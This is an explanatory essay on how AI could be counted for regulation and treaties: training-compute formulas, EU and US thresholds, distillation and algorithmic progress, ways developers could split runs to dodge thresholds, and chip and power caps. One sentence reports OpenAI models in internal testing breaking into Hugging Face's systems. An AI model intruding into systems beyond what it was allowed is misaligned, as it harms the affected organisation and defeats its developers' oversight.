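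Attribution is useful where inspectors can't look inside what they are counting. SALT II and START I counted each missile by what its type had done in tests, and an AI agreement could count every copy of a model as having the strongest ability testers have found in any copy. The record of START I suggests that such a rule can overcount one party much more than the other, as it did the United States, and that party will want to change the rule. It also suggests that an owner who really does reduce the danger needs some way to get credit for it. The bomber rule shows that attribution can also undercount, when the agreed number comes from bargaining and has little to do with what the object can carry.

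Better inspection justifies counting something closer to the danger. Fifteen years of inspections under START I gave both sides the experience to count actual warheads under New START. But inspectors can lose access long before a treaty ends. New START inspections stopped in 2020 and data exchange stopped in 2023, after which nobody outside Russia could check how many warheads its missiles carried. Part of the agreement could still be observed from space, because New START also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers and bombers in total, and silos and submarines were still visible by satellite. If an AI agreement moves from counting chips to counting something closer to the danger, it would be wise to keep the limit on chips as well.

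## Counting training compute

Lawmakers who want to single out the most advanced AI models have usually counted training compute. A developer can calculate the total from the model's design or from the chips that trained it. An auditor can do both and compare the results.

### Counting from the model's design

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies each of its weights, also called parameters, by some number and adds the result to a sum. That makes two operations per parameter, and engineers call this step a forward pass. In training, the chips then work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. Training on one token therefore takes about six operations per parameter:

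C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should apply the EU's AI Act. In one of the Commission's examples, the training compute for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

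The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token, but many recent models use only a small share of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 given in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Counting all parameters gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

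For long documents, the formula instead underestimates compute, because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. In a standard model that represents each token with 8,000 numbers, this work roughly equals all the other computation at 100,000 tokens, so the formula gives only about half the true figure.

### Counting from the hardware

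The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve. If 20,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, run for 35 days at 40% utilisation, the total is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

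Inspectors can count chips and time a run, but they learn the utilisation from the developer's logs. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and the share varies from one run to the next. In this example, the inspectors would get 1.8 × 10^25 if they assumed 30% utilisation and 3 × 10^25 if they assumed 50%.

Real errors can be larger. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware method. The developers measured utilisation while training their smaller model and found 85% in a stage that used long passages of text and 56% in a later stage. These measurements put the larger model's training compute at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times the estimate from a flat assumption of 30%. The developers call the flat assumption conservative, but for a regulator it is lenient because assuming low utilisation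 lowers the compute estimate.

Peak speed is ambiguous too, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of chip time for V3, on chips as fast as the H100. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, those hours would allow 9.9 × 10^24 operations, so the 3.3 × 10^24 from the design formula implies a utilisation of about 33%. That is plausible, so the two methods support each other. But DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed and halve the implied utilisation. Comparing the two methods would expose a developer who understated the total tenfold, but would probably miss one who hid a third of it.

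The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and asks providers to document their assumptions. It wants every operation to count equally, whatever its precision. With a 30% margin, a model reported at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of 10^25. The flat assumption in the *Thomson* example would have fallen far short of this standard.

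### The levels in law

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The guidelines add a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose this figure because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

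American policymakers chose a threshold ten times the EU's main one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered cloud companies that hosted clusters with fast internal networks and speeds above 10^20 operations per second, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recounts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws and a Senate bill kept the 10^26 threshold.

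| Rule | Level (FLOP) | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | Probable treatment as a general-purpose model | In use, not binding |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test, reduce risks and report incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents | Law since 2025 |
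| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties | Signed December 2025 |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 | Federal testing before release | Bill |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |

A model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore subject to the stricter European duties but falls below every American threshold in the table.

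Proposals for an outright ban vary even more. Of the eight international proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four would cap total training compute, one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. People who broadly agree that governments should stop dangerous training runs therefore differ by up to a factor of a thousand on how much compute makes a run dangerous.

A developer can pass 10^25 FLOP in training and still argue that the AI Act's duties do not apply yet, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research and development before release. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the legal writer Zhang Ying points out that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were still in internal testing, so it is open to interpretation whether the duties covered them.

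### What the European count includes

The Act counts "cumulative" compute. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of computation that counts and computation that doesn't.

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly changes the model's weights | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
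| Generating private synthetic data, including what the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier weights that the developer merges in or starts from | Training the teacher model in distillation |
| | Training reward models, which grade another model's answers |
| | Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

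Synthetic data is training material that a model produces. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

Even the exemption for repeated calculations can change the result noticeably. To save memory, chips can discard intermediate results and recompute them later. This adds at most a second forward pass, raising the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. A provider who counts from hardware logs without subtracting the recomputation would report up to a third too much.

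California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes by the developer. It does not mention teacher models or synthetic data.

### A teacher and a student

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the teacher counts as a systemic-risk model in Europe.

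To get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, the company then generates 10 trillion tokens of text with the teacher and uses them to train a student with 20 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text requires only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter per token, but the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, so this adds 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

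| What the rule counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| That and the teacher's forward passes | 5.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 2.9 × 10^25 | Yes |

Every row describes the same student model, with the same abilities. Under the Commission's guidelines, its training compute is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, because the total includes the teacher's forward passes but not the teacher's training.

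The rule on discarded data can reverse this result. If the teacher generates 100 trillion tokens and the company keeps the best 10 trillion, the forward passes alone come to 4 × 10^25. The student crosses the threshold once the teacher has generated more than about 22 trillion tokens. Counting the discarded tokens makes some sense, since careful selection probably makes the student better. But the company could bring the count back down to 1.2 × 10^24 by publishing the data, which would reduce its duties while giving everyone else the training material.

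The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated a student as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the student's own computation cost more than $5 million, so nobody had to add up the teacher's operations. The student in this example would still not have been covered, because its teacher is below 10^26 FLOP. But a student of a sufficiently large teacher would have been covered however little computation its own training took, as long as that computation cost more than $5 million.

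### How equal counts can hide unequal abilities

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, 90–99% of the computation that went into a model was for pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. More pre-training computation fairly reliably produced a more capable model. In a joint 2025 post, the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argued that this relationship has been weakening. DeepMind has to comply with the Act, so it has an interest in the question, but most of the argument rests on published results.

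Reasoning training is the clearest case. After pre-training, a developer has the model work through many difficult problems, such as mathematics with known answers, and reinforces the approaches that succeed. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although OpenAI has not published the compute used for either stage. Part of the gain came from letting o1-high think longer before it answered.

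DeepSeek's R1-Zero model provides firmer evidence. It scored 10% on a mathematics competition at the start of reasoning training and 71% after 8,000 steps. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model, so under a law that adds the two stages together, the model's training compute would increase by about 20%.

This problem may partly correct itself. Epoch AI found that developers were increasing reasoning compute tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four to five times a year. If reasoning training uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training, one more tenfold increase would make the two equal. After that, reasoning training can only grow about as fast as the company's whole supply of chips. Total compute would then rise with ability again, though a given total would correspond to a different level of ability than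 legislators had in mind when they chose 10^25.

Distillation has no such limit. In an early demonstration, researchers trained DistilBERT to imitate a larger model, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Companies now distill models routinely. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

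Generating synthetic data can also account for a large share of training compute. Microsoft trained phi-4 on text generated by the stronger GPT-4o, and producing that text took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute. Epoch AI considers this an extreme case. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data, but the Biden order did not. It is harder to say what should count when developers use models to build whole practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rules, as they did for the Chinese model Kimi K2. The EU's general rule seems to cover that work, but its list of examples does not include it.

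The omission of reward models is more deliberate. Under the EU guidelines, developers need not count the compute used to train a model that grades another model's answers. A developer may generate millions of answers to train such a grader, and the quality of the grading largely determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

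A model can become considerably more useful after training, without any change to its weights, by trying a problem many times, searching the web or running code. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a much better programmer in this way. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate inference, finds that neither the EU nor the Biden-era thresholds attached any duty to this kind of computation. Even an accurate count of training compute stays the same when a developer lets the model run a hundred times longer on a problem.

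### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms would loosen a fixed compute limit every year even if developers stopped inventing new stages of training. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues analyzed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months, an almost threefold drop each year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from five to 14 months, or from about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. In January 2025, Amodei guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

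GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 allow a rough check. Outside analysts estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, was at least as capable and used about 3 × 10^24. That is nearly a sevenfold drop, or about threefold a year. The true rate could be higher, because V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most tests, or lower, because DeepSeek also used a reasoning model as a teacher and the V3 figure excludes the compute used to train that teacher.

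If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in late 2026. If that ability was dangerous enough to justify special duties in 2023, a developer can now reach it without triggering them, using a training run 27 times smaller than the threshold.

### Is the European level out of date?

Many participants in the European debate think the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations should change. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

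The law firm Pinsent Masons gives arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold. Raising it would reduce the large number of models that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk, and would fit the EU's wider effort to simplify its digital rules. The argument for lowering it is that DeepSeek had shown how to build strong models with less compute.

These arguments concern two different purposes. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models in the world has to rise with the largest training runs. At Epoch AI's growth figure of four to five times a year for pre-training, it would go from 10^25 to around 10^27 in three years. But a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of ability has to fall, to roughly 4 × 10^23 over the same period. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 2,000, so no single number can serve both purposes. Article 51 of the law, as reproduced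 on ai-act-law.eu, doesn't settle which purpose applies. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect "the state of the art", which suggests raising it, but it also gives algorithmic improvements as a reason for amending it, which suggests lowering it.

The Commission could change the number without new legislation, but it has been slow to act:

- In February 2026, an internal note set out its priorities for the year's secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among them.
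- The same note put off work on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, as reported by Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.
- In April, tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.
- In September, *Beyond Training* still gave 10^25 as the level in force. By then the EU had already amended other parts of the Act.
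- In November, the Act's scientific panel discussed its first areas of work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations and four kinds of risk, but not the compute threshold.

The Commission has apparently left the threshold unchanged, and it now has practical consequences. On August 24, 2026, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

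### Splitting a run

A developer that wants to train a model with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP could divide the work among three subsidiaries. The first uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP and passes its final checkpoint to the second, which continues training with the same amount and passes the result to the third. Each reports a run below 10^25 FLOP. The developer could also train three models in parallel and average their weights, which sometimes produces a better model than any of the originals.

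As written, the European rules cover both tricks, because providers must count the compute used to train any weights they merge or start from. California's rule adds later training to the original total, but it refers to changes that "the developer" makes, so three legally separate companies might argue about which of them is the developer.

Spreading one training run across several data centres doesn't change its total compute, but each site's log then records only part of it. It also makes rules that apply to single clusters ineffective. Two sites that each run at 9 × 10^19 operations per second would both have been below the Biden order's cluster threshold, but together they would have exceeded it by 80%.

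Several records could reveal a divided run. A new model's predictions are almost random at first, so a training log that begins with a low error rate suggests that the weights came from somewhere else. If the first checkpoint of one run is identical to the last checkpoint of another, the first run continued the second. Network logs can show weights moving between companies, and invoices can show that a company rented chips. The most useful record is probably a complete log of a company's chip time. If the declared runs account for only 60% of that time, an auditor can ask what the rest was for.

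Companies can falsify logs, so auditors need a way to test them. An auditor could, for example, rerun a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint with the declared data and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. This requires access to the data, the code and suitable chips, which a company might grant its own regulator but is unlikely to grant a rival government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime can independently confirm, by technical means, that the reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

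### Can better rules repair the count?

One remedy is to add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. This would close the gap in the worked example, but it would also give every student a total of at least 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, including a tiny one that only corrects spelling. START I had a similar fault when it counted empty silos as full. A company that trains on a competitor's outputs also usually can't know how many parameters the competitor's model has, so it can't calculate this total. New York's original approach avoids both problems fairly well. It depended on whether the teacher was a frontier model, which is easier to find out than the teacher's exact compute, and its cost test excluded very small students.

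Another proposal is to count "effective compute", which is the actual number of operations multiplied by the improvement in training efficiency since a reference year. If efficiency has improved 27-fold since 2023, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP today counts as about 8 × 10^25. But the multiplier is very uncertain. Under the confidence interval from Ho and colleagues, three years of progress could mean anything from a sixfold to a 150-fold improvement. The same run would then count as somewhere between 1.8 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^26, so nobody could say whether it complied with a limit of 10^26.

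In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements and concluded that much of the measured progress came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If so, no single multiplier applies to a given year, because the multiplier depends on the size of the run. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so only the company itself can estimate its multiplier, and it has a reason to keep the estimate low. Effective compute makes more sense inside a company. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required new tests each time effective compute had grown fourfold, which the company could judge by comparing its new models with its own earlier ones.

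Scheduled revision is less ambitious but more promising. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold but sets no formula or schedule for doing so, which makes keeping the old number the easiest choice. A law could instead change the threshold by a set factor every year unless the responsible body decided otherwise. If the purpose is to find the most advanced models, the threshold could be a fixed share of the largest known training run, such as a tenth. The law could apply the threshold in force when a run began, to address companies' reasonable objection that they can't plan a six-month run around a changing threshold.

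Adjusting the compute limit by a fixed factor each year works mainly when progress is steady. As Epoch AI notes, policymakers could account for improvements in pre-training with periodic updates, but they don't know how much capability reasoning training, distillation and reward models each add, or how these methods interact. A yearly factor would not have accounted for the arrival of reasoning training in 2024. The body in charge would still have to revise which compute counts toward the limit, as well as the size of the limit.

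### Compute as a filter

Epoch AI's post gives good reasons for not giving up on compute. Companies allocate compute before training begins, so the AI Act can require providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Auditors can check the total afterwards against chip time and invoices. An operation is also the same in every company, whereas each company can choose its own tests of ability and how to run them.

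Epoch AI also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. A regulator who looks at the ten largest training runs of the year will probably see most of the new dangers, even if compute is a poor way to rank the danger of those ten. Distillation doesn't refute this, because a student model generally learns what its teacher can already do, and the teacher was above the reporting threshold. But within a year or two, the same capabilities will spread to models below the threshold, which nobody has to report.

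The serious error in using a compute threshold as a filter is to miss a dangerous model that falls below it. Such a model gets no special attention unless someone has the power to bring it under the rules. The Commission can designate a model of any size as a systemic risk, but the criteria for doing so were among the work it postponed in February 2026.

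## Counting chips and electricity

An outsider needs a developer's logs to add up its training operations. The chips that perform those operations are easier to count because somebody has to make, ship, install and power each one, so they are the closest equivalent in AI to missile launchers.

Few companies can make these chips. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction, describes the main bottlenecks. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor.

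Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the biggest systems contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the buildings need rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

But a silo can only launch missiles, while the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Chips can also be moved, unlike silos, and a server holding eight of them fits in a van.

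### Chips, speed and power

The simplest unit is the chip, but chips differ a lot in speed. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, sells a system that joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's rival system has 72. Each Huawei chip is only about a third as fast as Nvidia's, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, so Huawei's system has over five times as many chips but is a little less than twice as fast.

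H100-equivalents correct for this by weighting each chip by its speed. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, count an Ascend 910C as 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 as about 2.5 each.

Most AI chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a limit on speed has to specify the length of the numbers. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that never passed, covered data centres capable of 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second" without specifying that length. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the speed of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia as 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Its speed with 16-bit numbers is about half that, so the data centre would be above the bill's threshold if measured with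 8-bit numbers and below it if measured with 16-bit ones.

Total processing performance, which US export controls use, removes most of this ambiguity by multiplying speed by bit length:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. Each step counts as two operations. An H100 can perform 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many steps on numbers half as long. The formula ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

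A drafter can also count electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses IT power, the electrical capacity that a site's computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. To estimate peak power for the whole site, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for cloud giants such as Google or Amazon and by 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence. About 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

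### A draft treaty that starts at 16 chips

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, have written the most detailed proposal based on counting chips. It appears as a paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website. They describe the numbers in the website version as best guesses.

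The central term is the "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100-equivalents are 15,840 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or a total processing performance of 253,440. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task. One example in *Article II* of the draft is three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. By Epoch AI's weights, an owner could have six B200s or 21 Ascend 910Cs without exceeding the threshold. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected.

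Within 120 days, each country would have to move all its covered clusters into declared facilities and register them with a new International Superintelligence Agency. The register would list where the chips are, their type and number, how they connect, and their serial numbers where available. Each country would update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and let the agency watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction, much as START I counted an empty silo until its owner destroyed it.

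The agency would track new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared cluster. It would monitor the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but non-members normally could not buy any. The rules for chipmaking machines would be stricter, even between members, because a country could join the treaty, build a chip industry and then leave.

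The treaty also limits training:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, with the training code and supervised access to the data |
| Above 10^23, if it trains an existing model further | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

Any further training of a model that predates the treaty falls under the lower ceiling of 10^23. The agency could demand checkpoints or pause a run that showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars by a two-thirds vote of its council.

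The treaty's ceiling applies to training operations, and there is no limit on how many chips a country may own. Sixteen H100-equivalents is the threshold for registration and monitoring. A country could therefore legally keep millions of chips in declared facilities, then attempt a breakout with them. The researchers recognise this, and note that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on inspections and enforcement, with military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

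### From chips to training time

One can check whether 16 is a sensible number by converting chips into training time. Sixteen H100s have a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. At 40% utilisation they achieve 6.3 × 10^15, so they need 1.58 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 25,000 seconds, or seven hours, for the same training.

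| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1,112,000 (Colossus 2, Tennessee) | 23 seconds | 4 minutes | 38 minutes |

The time in the last row is theoretical, since starting up a run on a million chips takes longer than that. But it shows why annual visits would be useless and the treaty needs inspectors on site at large clusters all the time.

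Sixteen chips fit the main ceiling well. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so the owner would probably replace them before reaching 10^24 FLOP. (With 8-bit numbers the time falls to two and a half years, because the treaty counts each 8-bit operation in full.)

The fit with the treaty's lower limits is much worse. An owner with 16 unregistered chips could pass the reporting level in under three weeks and break the ban on further training of existing models in six months. Halving the cluster size would only double these times. Both acts would be illegal, but nobody would be monitoring the chips. This gap matters because the lower ceiling covers reasoning training, which can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute.

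Better algorithms would widen the gap. MIRI's researchers assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year, so the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor would shrink by two-thirds annually. A threshold of sixteen H100 chips would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three. Ordinary home computers would eventually exceed it. The researchers doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to ban research that improves training methods, though such research is probably harder to police than chips.

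### Limits stated in megawatts

Two proposals from 2026 would limit electricity. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate. It would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on the safety of AI products, jobs, electricity bills and the environment. The bill defines an AI data centre as everything on one site, or on connected sites, that is under common ownership or control and meets either of these conditions:

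- it develops or runs AI models "at scale";
- it has a rated capacity or peak load above 20 MW, and its design either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools the hardware with liquid.

The rack and cooling tests separate AI from ordinary data centres fairly well. Cottier and Bye note that modern AI servers tend to use over ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. The phrase "at scale" is much vaguer, and the bill does not define it.

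At Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, 20 MW of IT power supports about 23,500 H100-equivalents, nearly 1,500 times the MIRI line. Those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 30 hours, so a 20 MW threshold is far too high to guard against a secret training run. But the bill also aims to protect jobs and shield households from higher electricity costs, and small clusters hardly affect either.

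The bill's ban on upgrades is its most useful detail for anyone drafting a treaty. SALT I froze the number of silos but let each side put better missiles in them. A freeze on new buildings alone would similarly let companies put better chips in existing data centres. The bill counts server racks as part of the data centre, so replacing them would probably be an upgrade, though the text leaves that for a court to decide.

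The venture capitalist Albert Wenger made the other proposal in August, in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*. He wants the United States and China to agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. Other countries could join and might receive a larger allowance. He argues that self-improving AI systems would need huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay them considerably. He borrows his verification methods from nuclear inspections. Countries would declare data centres of a gigawatt or more, account for processors and memory chips, and admit inspectors, sometimes at short notice.

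Wenger gives no figure for the cap, and it would not apply to existing sites, where a company could replace the chips with faster ones. The gigawatt threshold for declarations would probably cover no Chinese sites. In November 2026, only one site in Epoch AI's ranking had more than 1,000 MW of current IT power, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 had 946 MW, and Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest in China, had 170 MW.

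The rule would also have to specify which megawatts count. Colossus 2 has less than a gigawatt of IT power, but it would need about 1,320 MW with Epoch AI's default allowance for cooling. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the site's own generating capacity at about 1,300 MW. A utility's meter would show little of the power used, because it comes mainly from the company's own gas turbines. An inspector would have to check the turbines, some of which are across the state border in Mississippi, or gas deliveries.

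### What a megawatt buys

A fixed cap on power usually allows more computation each time chips improve. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX has disclosed that the first cluster at Colossus 2 used about 110,000 newer GB200 chips and 210 megawatts. That is 1.9 kilowatts per chip, 50% more than the H100, but each GB200 does 2.5 times the work.

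| Chip | Kilowatts per chip | Chips on 100 MW | H100-equivalents on 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.3 | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| GB200 | 1.9 | 52,000 | 131,000 |
| GB300 | 2.0 | 50,000 | 125,000 |

Moving from the H100 to the GB200 therefore allows two-thirds more computation under the same megawatt cap. Whole sites show a similar change. Intelligent CIO North America reports that the older Colossus 1 had about 275,000 H100-equivalents on 352 MW, which is 780 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has 1,175 per megawatt. The gain may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the power figure for Colossus 1 may include cooling.

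The GB300 seems to break the pattern only because H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, while Nvidia put most of that chip's improvements into memory and 4-bit arithmetic. A similar limitation may explain why Epoch AI expects a new building at Horinger, using Huawei's next generation of chips, to add only 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 MW, well below the present ratio of H100-equivalents to megawatts.

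A treaty could lower the megawatt cap each year to offset these gains, but the parties would have to agree on a figure for chip efficiency, so they would be counting H100-equivalents anyway.

### The same limit in two countries

Epoch AI's figures for Horinger and Colossus 2 show that a limit can be equal in one unit and very unequal in another.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 is larger by |
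|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 113,000 | 440,000 | 3.9 times |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 times |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 times |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 476 | 1,175 | 2.5 times |

If the United States and China could each add 1,000 MW, American companies using the chips in Colossus 2 would gain about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, while Chinese companies using Huawei chips would gain fewer than half a million. A cap of one million chips each would widen the gap, allowing the American companies 2.5 million H100-equivalents and the Chinese companies 760,000. Only a cap in H100-equivalents would treat the two countries equally. China has abundant energy but a shortage of good chips, so its negotiators would have good reason to refuse a power cap, which would restrict the resource it has plenty of.

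China might refuse an equal freeze in any unit because it would lock in China's disadvantage, as a freeze on nuclear arsenals would. Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing capacity as Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

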